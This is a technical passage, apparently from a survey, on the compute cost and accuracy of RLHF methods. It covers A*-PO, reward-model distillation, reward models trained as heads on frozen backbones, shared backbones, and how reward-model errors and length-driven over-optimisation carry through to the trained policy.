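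The regression itself probably contributes little to this speed. Suppose the reference model solves a problem in two of its eight attempts. Brantley and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.5 in the offline stage, which gives a $\hat V$ of 0.48, so the target is 0.52 for a correct answer and −0.48 for a wrong one. During training they lowered $\beta$ to 0.001, so the log-ratio for a correct answer would have to reach 520 to meet the target. Even a log-ratio of 20 contributes only 0.02 to the bracket. In effect, each update is a policy-gradient step with 0.48 as a fixed baseline. A*-PO saves time because this baseline requires neither a value network nor a group of fresh responses.

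Its guaranteed convergence rate is slower than REBEL's, even though it was faster in hours. In the general case, part of its bound shrinks only like $T^{-1/8}$, so halving that part takes 256 times as many steps. REBEL's bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many.

Brantley and colleagues also used the offline responses to filter the training problems, removing every problem that the reference model failed in all eight attempts. With the 3-billion-parameter model, this cut training time by 28% and slightly raised accuracy. All eight attempts at such a problem get the same score, so the result fits Razin and colleagues' explanation of slow training.

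These experiments did not use a learned reward model. Checking an answer takes almost no compute, but scoring eight extra responses per prompt with a large reward model would add to the compute needed for the offline stage.

### Training on older responses

Newer methods relax the requirement that each response come from the latest policy. According to *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026), large training runs often violate it because the policy moves far from the one that generated the responses. GRPO corrects for this difference as PPO does, by weighting each term by a probability ratio and clipping that ratio.

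Regression makes this correction unnecessary. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* describes a successor to A*-PO called OAPL, in which a separate copy of the policy generates the responses and receives the new weights only periodically. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) uses the same kind of target as A*-PO, measured from the copy instead of the reference model:

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{copy}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x).$$

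As with margin matching, the solution doesn't depend on which model wrote the responses if they cover the target well. Generation can then continue while the policy trains, instead of the two taking turns. A fixed target therefore saves computing time compared with a policy gradient, while still allowing training on some new responses.

### Distillation on fixed pairs

Computing time falls most when the policy generates no responses during training. By a rough count of operations, distillation on fixed pairs should take only a little more computing than DPO. A backward pass through a network takes about twice as much computing as a forward pass, so for each response DPO needs the equivalent of three forward passes through the policy and one through the reference model. Distillation adds one more to score the response, if the reward model is the same size. By this estimate, distillation would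 take 3.75 hours where DPO took 3 in *Beyond RLHF*, not counting the time to train the reward model.

Fixed scores also save time when developers train more than once, because every distillation run can reuse the same scored dataset. PPO also scores each response only once, but it has to generate and score new responses for every run, such as when developers try a different $\beta$.

Distillation shortens the time to finish a run, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the time to reach a given quality. DPO finished in a twentieth of PPO's time on TL;DR, but with a far lower win rate. More updates on the same pairs may not close this gap, since Swamy and colleagues found that training on fresh responses worked better even with equal numbers of gradient steps. Distillation on fixed pairs is faster than policy-gradient training for developers who can accept the quality those pairs allow, or who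 can sample and score enough responses beforehand to raise it.

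## What it costs to train a reward model as a small head on a frozen language model

The estimate that distillation on fixed pairs takes only a quarter more computing than DPO left out the training of the reward model. *Beyond RLHF* describes this training as a small extra burden, because "it usually suffices to train a shallow network" on a language model's frozen backbone, but reports no experiment to support this. Simple arithmetic can check whether the training takes little computing, but whether a shallow network is good enough depends on how accurate such reward models are.

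### Fitting a head to stored vectors

The frozen language model turns a prompt and a response into a vector $h(x,y)$, usually the output of its last layer at the final token. A linear head then computes the score as $r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$. In Llama 3 8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers, so the head has 4,097 parameters.

If the backbone is frozen, the vectors stay the same throughout training. Developers can run the backbone once over every response, save the vectors and unload the model. With a linear head, the usual reward-model loss becomes

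$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(w \cdot [h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

The constant $b$ cancels, leaving logistic regression on the differences between vectors. This problem has no bad local minima, so the result depends little on the starting weights.

A head this small can still overfit. With 4,096 or fewer pairs, it can nearly always fit every label, including the wrong ones. Its margins then keep growing as training continues, as DPO's do, so the size of a distilled policy's targets would depend mostly on when the head's training stopped. Developers can avoid this by penalising large weights or collecting more pairs.

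### Operations and memory for an 8-billion-parameter model

A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token. Suppose a dataset has 60,000 pairs of 500-token responses, or 60 million tokens. Running an 8-billion-parameter backbone over them takes about $10^{18}$ operations. Full training adds a backward pass, so one epoch takes about $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common compromise between freezing the backbone and training all of it. It freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix, the product of two thin matrices. At rank 32, the corrections for Llama 3 8B have about 84 million weights, or 1% of the model. The backward pass still goes through the whole backbone, but it skips the gradients for the original weights, which about halves its computation.

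| | Frozen backbone | LoRA | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, first epoch | $1 \times 10^{18}$ | $2 \times 10^{18}$ | $3 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Operations, each later epoch | $3 \times 10^{9}$ | $2 \times 10^{18}$ | $3 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Memory for weights, gradients and optimiser | 16 GB | 17 GB | 128 GB |

The memory figures are based on two bytes per weight for a frozen model. Full training with the Adam optimiser needs about 16 bytes per weight, because it also stores a gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. For this model, the total is more than a single 80 GB GPU can hold. The stored vectors for all 120,000 responses take up only 1 GB.

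Freezing therefore reduces the compute for the first epoch only by a factor of three. The large savings are in memory and in later epochs, which take almost no compute. LoRA also saves most of that memory, although it has to store intermediate results for the backward pass.

How much this saving matters depends on how the policy is trained. An A100 GPU running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 2 hours to compute the vectors and 6 hours to run one epoch of full training. Training the 8-billion-parameter chat model in *Beyond RLHF* took about seven days on four A100s, or 672 GPU-hours. Freezing the reward model would have saved less than 1% of that time.

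The reward model accounts for a larger share of the total compute when distillation uses fixed pairs. The next table shows the compute for one pass over the same pairs, in units of one forward pass, with all models the same size.

| Method | Policy training | Reference model | Reward-model training | Scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Distillation, head on the reference model | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
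| Distillation, head on another frozen model | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Distillation, fully trained reward model | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

The method in the second row takes no more computing than DPO, because the reference model has to process every response anyway and the same pass produces the vectors. The claim in *Beyond RLHF* is most accurate for this case. With a fully trained reward model, distillation takes twice as much computing as DPO, so DPO's 3 hours on TL;DR would become 6, compared with the 2.5 days that PPO took.

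Scoring a new response takes as much computation with a frozen backbone as with a trained one, because the head's input vector comes from a full forward pass through the backbone. Scoring a million new 500-token responses with an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about $8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, more than twice as many as an epoch of full training on the 60,000 pairs. Developers who train on new responses would save more computation by using a smaller reward model than by freezing a large one.

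### Training thousands of reward models

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reusing Embeddings* that researchers should study reward models on stored vectors. To measure the saving, they timed training on 10,000 samples and evaluation on 4,000. A three-layer network with fewer than 600,000 parameters took 28 seconds on a CPU, using vectors from the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2B. Training Gemma 2B itself with LoRA took 4,755 seconds on a V100 GPU, about 170 times as long.

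That ratio excludes the time to compute the vectors. The same paper estimates that 6 million forward passes through a 2-billion-parameter model take more than 100 hours on V100s. If each sample is a pair, the 14,000 samples contain 28,000 responses, and processing them at that rate would take about half an hour. Including this time lowers the ratio from 170 to about 3, in line with the operation counts above.

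The advantage grows when developers reuse the vectors. Sun, Shen and colleagues trained and evaluated 12,000 reward models in about 22 hours on one CPU server, varying the number of comparisons and the error rate of the labels. Before distilling a reward model, a developer could use the same approach to choose how strongly to regularise the head, or to train an ensemble of heads on different subsets of the data. But all the heads would depend on the same vectors, so they would probably share some mistakes.

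### Frozen and trained backbones compared

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested most directly whether a frozen backbone suffices, in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They built reward models from an instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, using 8,000, 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection. In one version they trained only a small nonlinear head on the frozen backbone, in a second they also trained the backbone with LoRA, and in a third they added a loss that preserved the backbone's ability to generate text.

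The table shows how often each reward model picked the preferred response. The first column of results uses held-out comparisons from the same collection. The other two use kinds of data the models weren't trained on: HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgments of answers to MT-Bench questions.

| Training pairs | Backbone | Same source (%) | HHH-Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) |
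|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | LoRA | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | LoRA with text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | LoRA | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | LoRA with text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | LoRA | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | LoRA with text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

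On familiar data, the frozen version improved by only 1.6 points with 50 times as many comparisons, and all of that gain came before 40,000 comparisons. The LoRA version improved by 6 points and was still improving at the largest dataset. The frozen vectors seem to lack some of the information that predicts preferences, or to hold it in a form that a small head can't use, and more labels don't fix either problem.

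Freezing did help in one case. With 8,000 comparisons, the frozen version beat plain LoRA by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment and matched it on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the head's random starting weights. Early in training, gradients passing through a random head push the backbone's vectors in arbitrary directions, which can damage features useful on unfamiliar text.

Their remedy keeps the model's original language-modelling head and trains it on the preferred responses while the reward head learns from the comparisons. The text loss has a weight of only 0.01. This version had the highest accuracy at every dataset size and on every test, including the case where freezing had beaten plain LoRA. It is therefore a better option than freezing for developers worried about damaging the backbone.

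The experiment uses a small backbone, and vectors from a larger model might contain more of what a head needs. The trained versions use LoRA, so the table doesn't show how full training would compare. Yang and colleagues fully trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the text loss. It scored 87.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, while an ordinary reward model with the same base and data scored 84.7. They don't report results for a frozen version at that size.

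Operation counts can also underestimate actual training time. In their experiments, two epochs of LoRA on 40,000 comparisons took about 30 GPU-hours for the 2-billion-parameter model and 94 for a 7-billion-parameter one on A6000 GPUs, many times longer than an efficient run would need. Avoiding repeated passes through the backbone can therefore save days in practice, even if the ideal saving is a few hours.

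The results of Sun, Shen and colleagues are more favourable to frozen backbones, but their datasets were smaller, with 500 to 10,000 comparisons. They labelled the comparisons with an existing reward model and added errors to the labels, with error rates from about 5% to 45%. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, heads on stored vectors matched Gemma 2B trained with LoRA. On the helpfulness data, the heads did worse than the LoRA model, which gained more from additional and cleaner labels. When labels were few or very noisy, the heads did as well or better, and their results varied less between runs.

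Together, the two studies suggest that a frozen backbone is a reasonable choice when there are only a few thousand comparisons or the labels are very unreliable. Huang and colleagues trained their TL;DR reward models on about 93,000 comparisons, which is in the range where training the backbone helped.

Another way to save memory and compute is to train a smaller model in full. Full training of a 1-billion-parameter model needs about 16 GB, as much as the weights of a frozen 8-billion-parameter model. An epoch on the 60,000 pairs takes about $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, less than half of what the larger model needs for one pass over the same pairs, and scoring new responses takes an eighth of the compute. The available evidence suggests that the larger frozen model is more accurate, though. In every setting that Sun, Shen and colleagues tried, heads on Gemma 2B's vectors beat a reward model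 trained from the smaller GPT-2. GPT-2 is several years older than Gemma, so a newer small model might do better.

### ArmoRM and the reward models used for distillation

ArmoRM, which supplied the scores for the chat experiments with REBEL and preference distillation, appears to be a strong example of a head that takes little compute to train on a frozen backbone. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built it from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They ran the backbone over responses that already had ratings, saved the resulting vectors and fitted a linear layer with a standard regression program on a CPU. The layer has about 78,000 weights and predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

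A second small network combines the ratings into one score. It takes the backbone's vector for the prompt as input and computes a weight for each rating. Safety, for example, should get a large weight when a prompt could lead to a harmful answer and a small one when the prompt is a request for help with mathematics. Wang and colleagues trained this network on a single A6000 GPU. They also subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings, so that answers would not score well just because they were long.

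ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, close to the 89.3 of a reward model with 340 billion parameters. But its frozen backbone came from a reward model already trained on preference comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. That model scored 83.6 by itself, so the new heads added 5.4 points, some of which probably came from the additional datasets used to train them. Testing whether a shallow network is enough would require training the same heads on the original Llama 3, and Wang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

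The earlier training took much more compute than training the heads. Yang and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter model on preference_700K, the public collection also used to train ArmoRM's parent. If the collection has 700,000 pairs of 500-token responses, an epoch of full training takes about $3.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or 75 hours on an A100 at the speed assumed above. ArmoRM's last stage needed little compute because its parent had already been trained. Developers who download ArmoRM don't have to run either stage, and this is probably the most common reason an extra reward model adds little compute to distillation.

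The TL;DR experiments in *Beyond RLHF* don't support the claim about frozen backbones either, because their reward model was probably trained in full. The paper never mentions freezing the backbone, and it lists the same settings for the reward model as for supervised fine-tuning, which updated every weight. The learning rate of 0.000003 is close to the 0.000002 that Yang and colleagues used for full training and far below the 0.001 that Wang and colleagues used for ArmoRM's small combining network.

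Reward-model training was also a substantial part of the work in Fisch and colleagues' experiments. They trained each reward model for 3,000 steps on batches of 64 pairs, or 192,000 pairs counting repeats, and each policy for 10,000 steps on batches of 16, or 160,000 pairs. The ensemble version of their method needed five reward models.

### Where preferences form in the network

If preferences form only in the last few layers, developers might get most of the benefit of full training by training those layers and freezing the rest. Training the last three of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers would take about 1.2 forward passes' worth of computing per epoch and about 25 GB of memory, compared with 3 forward passes' worth and 128 GB for full training.

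Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector, and the reward head computes its score from the final vector. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) applied the head to this vector after every layer and recorded the layer at which the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses first reached half its final size. The test used about 695 pairs from RewardBench and two reward models built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

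In one of them, Skywork-Reward, the gap reached half its size about 90% of the way through the network, at around layer 29 of 32. The last three layers also made the largest direct contributions to the score. In ArmoRM the halfway point came earlier, between 64% and 78% of the way through, and varied much more from pair to pair. ArmoRM's figures are harder to interpret because it has 19 reward directions instead of one, and Nadaf used their average.

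A second test complicates the case for training only the top layers, which Skywork-Reward's result seems to favour. Nadaf replaced the output of one component at a time with its output for the other response in the pair, and measured how much the score changed. For one helpfulness pair in Skywork-Reward, replacing components in the first two layers changed the score most, while replacing the late components with the largest direct contributions had almost no effect. Across three pairs per model, a component's direct contribution did not predict the effect of replacing it (the average rank correlation was −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM).

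The large effects in early layers don't mean that those layers need retraining, because replacing the first layer's output changes most of what the later layers receive about the words. The score would change a lot even if reward training had left the first layer unchanged. Both tests show where a finished reward model computes its score, but neither compares it with the language model it started from. The case for freezing depends on which layers had to change to make that computation possible. Training different numbers of top layers on the same comparisons would test this more directly.

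### When a small class of rewards is an advantage

The theory in *Beyond RLHF* gives a statistical reason to prefer simple reward models. Its Assumption 5 requires the class of policies to include the distribution proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\gamma}$ for every reward model $r$, so these distributions cannot outnumber the policies. The paper relates this to the generator–verifier gap, the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. If the gap is large, the class of reward models can be much smaller than the class of policies, and learning a reward model can take far fewer comparisons.

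The proofs show how the size of the class matters. With $N_R$ reward models to choose from and $n$ comparisons, the mean squared error of the fitted preference probabilities is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{4\ln(N_R/\delta)}{n}.$$

A head with 4,097 parameters of 16 bits each has $2^{65{,}552}$ possible settings, so $\ln N_R$ is about 45,000. For all 8 billion parameters, $\ln N_R$ is about 89 billion. A squared error between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. Getting it below 1 takes about 180,000 comparisons for the head and 350 billion for the full network.

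The head was less accurate on familiar data at every size Yang and colleagues tried, even though by this measure it should have a very large advantage. One reason is that parameter counts greatly overestimate how many comparisons a pretrained network needs. Training starts from useful weights and changes them only a little, so it never reaches most of the possible settings.

The other reason is that the bound holds only if one of the reward models in the class is correct. If none is, part of the error shrinks with more data, and the rest, which is the error of the best reward model in the class, remains. A small class reduces the first part and may increase the second. The frozen version's accuracy stayed near 64% from 40,000 to 400,000 comparisons, even though its bound would keep shrinking in proportion to $1/n$. This is consistent with the second part dominating.

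In experiments by Swamy and colleagues, small reward models selected summaries well. This supports the idea that judging is simple, but it is weaker evidence that freezing the backbone works, because a small network can learn new features of the text that matter to people, while a head can only combine features the backbone already computes.

*Beyond RLHF* also defends Assumption 5 by arguing that developers often build the reward model on the frozen backbone of the fine-tuned policy. But a shared backbone doesn't guarantee that the policy can match every reward. Suppose the prompt is a sudoku puzzle and the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. Checking a completed grid is easy, but a policy that matches this reward at a small $\gamma$ has to solve the puzzle, one token at a time. When answers are much harder to produce than to check, it is less plausible that the policy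 class contains every distribution the rewards imply.

### Sharing one backbone between the policy and the reward model

A reward model can also need less memory if it shares the policy's backbone. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, tried this with PPO, which normally keeps four networks in memory. Their method, Hydra-RLHF, gives one model two heads, one that predicts the next token and one that scores the response. They trained both heads and the backbone together by adding the reward-model loss, usually weighted by 0.1, to the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

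They then froze this model and added two sets of LoRA weights, one for the policy and one for the value network. Switching off the LoRA weights recovers the original model, which serves as both the reference model and the reward model. One copy of the backbone can therefore replace four. With Llama 7B, this cut the memory for model weights from 53 GB to 16 GB. The freed memory allowed batches four times as large, and the time per sample fell from 18.8 to 6.5 seconds.

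At this size, the shared reward model scored higher than a separate one on held-out comparisons from all four datasets, although the difference was negligible on TL;DR (69.4% against 69.3%). The largest gain was on a collection of assistant dialogues, from 76.8% to 85.5%. These results fit Yang and colleagues' finding that a text-generation loss helps a reward model. Both studies trained the backbone on the comparisons, so neither shows that a head on a frozen language model would do as well.

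Distillation needs no value network, so sharing a backbone is simpler than in PPO. A developer training on fresh responses could keep one frozen backbone, a reward head and a single set of LoRA weights for the policy. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this would replace three copies of the weights with one and save about 32 GB. The reward head needs vectors computed with the LoRA weights switched off, because it was trained on the frozen backbone's vectors and training the policy changes them. The pass that computes the reference model's log-probabilities already runs with the LoRA weights off, so it can also produce the scores with almost no extra computation. Sharing saves less when distilling on fixed pairs, because developers can compute the scores and reference log-probabilities beforehand and then unload both models.

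Sharing hurts performance when the model is small. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model OPT, joint training lowered the average win rate before reinforcement learning from 49.1% to 43.5%, as judged by GPT-4 against the other methods in the study. After PPO, the shared version won 52.3% and the version with separate models 56.6%. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacks the capacity to learn both tasks well. With Llama 7B, joint training left the win rate before reinforcement learning unchanged at about 48.5%, and after PPO the shared version won 55.5% and the separate version 50.7%.

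## How errors in the reward model reach the policy

Even the most accurate version in Yang and colleagues' comparison of reward models picked the wrong response for 27% of held-out pairs. Distillation passes such mistakes on to the policy. Suppose the reward model's score is a response's true quality plus an error $\Delta(x,y)$. A policy that matches every reward margin is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi^*(y \mid x)\, e^{\Delta(x,y)/\beta},$$

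where $\pi^*$ is the RLHF optimum for the true quality. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had scores of 1, 2 and 0. If the reward model wrongly gives C a 3, C's probability at $\beta = 1$ rises from 5% to 53%, and the average true score falls to 0.76, below the reference model's 1.10. At $\beta = 2$, the policy gives C 35% and the average is 0.97. A larger $\beta$ therefore limits the damage but does not remove it.

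PPO has the same optimum, so reinforcement learning gives no protection against this error. The methods differ in which errors affect the policy. When distillation uses fixed responses, only errors on those responses enter the targets, so an inflated score for C does no direct harm if C is not in the data. But the reward model also never scores the policy's new responses. A policy that learns to write slightly longer summaries might go on to write them twice as long as any in the data, and the distillation loss would not penalize them. PPO would get a score for each of these summaries, which helps if the reward model gives them low scores. If it overrates them, the update makes them more likely, and the next batch contains more of them.

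### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. DPO and IPO have no separate reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that as the policy moves away from the reference model, its quality deteriorates in much the same way.

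They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 TL;DR comparisons. They tried seven values of $\beta$ with each of three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops widening a pair's implicit margin once it reaches 1. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with the human-written ones at four points during a single pass over the data and again at the end.

With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a small $\beta$, which let the policy move furthest, mostly did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to deteriorate, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. With 256 posts, the sampling error on each win rate is about 3 points, so the overall rise and fall is more reliable than any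 single comparison.

To describe the curve, Rafailov and colleagues used a formula that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had fitted to RLHF in 2023:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Here $R$ is the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so the data don't establish that this formula is the right one.

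Developers could stop training when the win rate peaks, but the usual training statistics hardly help them find that point. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on held-out pairs had much relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Finding the peak therefore requires generating responses and having people or another model judge them.

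The policies exploited summary length. The smaller the model, the more closely its implicit reward followed length. A length penalty changed the curve but did not prevent the decline, so the policies must have exploited other features too.

These experiments did not test reward-model distillation. The closest method they tested was IPO, which amounts to distillation with a very crude reward. IPO over-optimised less than DPO, which suggests that finite targets help. But when Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two paths through a tree, IPO moved probability to paths outside the data, as DPO and SLiC did.

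### Explicit and implicit rewards on unfamiliar text

One argument for training a separate reward model is that it makes fewer mistakes than the reward implicit in a DPO policy. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using Gemma and Mistral models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward on one of three preference datasets, then measured how often each picked the preferred response on held-out pairs and on five other datasets.

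The explicit reward model and the implicit reward performed about equally on familiar data, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. The explicit model also did better when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the responses changed, to ones written by Llama 3.

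The difference affected the trained policies too. Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and labeled the model's new responses with one of the two rewards. Ordinary DPO had brought its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate to 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap to individual tokens. Suppose the only training pair has "Yes" as the preferred answer and "No" as the rejected one, and the backbone is frozen. The language model has an output vector $u_v$ for each token $v$, and the token's log-probability is $u_v \cdot h(x)$ minus a term that is the same for all tokens. A gradient step on the implicit margin moves $u_{\text{Yes}}$ towards $h(x)$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ away from it.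 The vectors for "Sure" and "Nope" do not change, so the implicit margin between those answers remains zero.

An explicit reward model processes the answer before scoring it, so the same training pair moves its head's weights in the direction $h(x,\text{Yes}) - h(x,\text{No})$. If the backbone represents "Sure" much like "Yes" and "Nope" much like "No", the head will score "Sure" above "Nope" even if neither word appeared in training. Razin and colleagues prove this contrast for frozen backbones and one-token responses.

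For longer responses, the implicit reward can even change in the wrong direction, because raising the probability of one wording lowers the probability of others that could appear in the same place. Razin and colleagues trained four small language models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still perfect, but the implicit ones were correct about 2% of the time.

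They then trained both kinds on larger preference datasets, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
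| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit reward models were better when the wording changed, but after training on chat, the implicit ones were 10 points better on mathematics and code. Explicit reward models therefore do not always generalise better. The studies also disagree about familiar chat data, where Lin and colleagues found no gap and Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points. The studies used different models and settings, and the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

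Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit rewards are less accurate because the model has to learn to write good responses as well as judge them. They used a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point of a network once and returning to the start, which is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward identified correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit one, although the model could not produce any. Swamy and colleagues' argument that judging is simpler than writing may still explain why RLHF gives better policies than DPO, but it doesn't explain why implicit rewards are less accurate.

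The token-level explanation also applies to distillation, because the student's margins are implicit rewards even though the teacher is an explicit reward model. Both studies trained implicit rewards on labels, not on a reward model's scores, but the argument about output vectors holds for any loss on the policy's log-probabilities. Even if the reward model scores "Sure" as highly as "Yes", the policy will learn this only if the training responses include "Sure". Scoring several differently worded responses to each prompt should transfer more of the teacher's knowledge than scoring the original pair.

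### Training against the worst plausible reward model

When developers don't know which reward model to trust, they can train the policy against several. Fisch and colleagues propose choosing the policy whose improvement over the reference model is largest under the least favourable reward model in a set $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\max_\pi\, \min_{r \in \mathcal{S}}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

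Subtracting the reference model's average score makes the reward models comparable, since each has its own arbitrary zero point.

Their Theorem 2 turns this objective into a supervised problem. The proof swaps the maximum and the minimum, so that each reward model gets its own best policy $\pi_r$. For one prompt, the largest value of the average score minus the KL penalty is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. Writing each reward in terms of its optimal policy, as DPO does, and subtracting its average over the reference model's responses leaves

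$$\beta\log Z_r(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

The least favourable reward model is therefore the one whose optimal policy is closest to the reference model in forward KL divergence. By the theorem, that policy is the solution.

Fisch and colleagues relax this into a loss that gradient descent can minimise:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r, \pi) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

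The first term lets the policy follow whichever reward model it already fits best, and the paper's code chooses again for each batch. The second term favours the reward models that require the smallest change. Apart from a constant, it is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the reference model's responses, so developers can sample those once, before training. It also discourages the policy from shifting probability from these responses to ones that nobody has scored.

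The swap in the proof is valid if $\mathcal{S}$ contains every weighted average of its members. A finite set of different reward models does not, so the proof does not cover that case. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and one reward model scores them 1 and 0 while the other scores them 0 and 1. Any move away from even odds does worse under one of the reward models, so the best worst-case policy is the reference model itself, with a value of 0. But the theorem selects a policy that gives one response 73% at $\beta = 1$, and its worst-case value is −0.34. The minimum of the relaxed loss at $\gamma = 1$ also favors one response, giving it 71%. When two reward models directly contradict each other, this method moves the policy toward one of them, although the objective it was derived from would keep the policy at the reference model.

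The version with a single reward model avoids the problem. Proposition 4 shows that adding the KL term to ordinary distillation is equivalent to considering every reward function whose margins are within some mean squared difference of the reward model's. This set contains every average of its members. Developers can therefore allow for some error in a reward model without training a second one, though the allowance may be small. In the two-response example, one reward model with a margin of 1 gives the policy a margin of 0.895 at $\gamma = 1$ and 0.999 at $\gamma = 0.01$, the largest $\gamma$ in the paper's experiments. The KL term should matter more for whole responses, because the divergence accumulates over many tokens.

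### The length-bias experiment

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on TL;DR comparisons with a built-in length bias. They trained a reward model as an oracle and relabelled every pair with it, so that the same model could define and measure quality. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the oracle preferred the longer summary 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% or 80% of the time.

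Every label in these sets agrees with the oracle, so the bias comes only from which pairs are included. The experiment therefore tests the effect of misleading patterns in correctly labelled data. The sets that favour short summaries are harder because their pattern is the opposite of the oracle's general preference for longer summaries.

All the policies and reward models started from PaLM 2 XS. The methods were IPO, DPO with and without the KL term, distillation from one reward model with and without the KL term, and distillation from an ensemble with the KL term. The ensemble for each training set had five reward models, trained on subsets of that set in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time, respectively. Each policy was measured by how much it raised the oracle's average score over that of the supervised starting model.

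When the longer summary won in at most half the pairs, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO, and the ensemble was generally the best. When it won in more than 60% of pairs, distillation from a single reward model did best and clearly beat DPO and IPO. DPO with an added KL term did no better than the distillation methods. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the reward model's scores rather than the pessimism.

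The single reward model learned from the same biased pairs as DPO, so it had no extra information about quality. Its advantage over DPO fits the finding that explicit reward models are more robust to changes in wording, but the experiment can't separate the effect of this robustness from that of finite targets.

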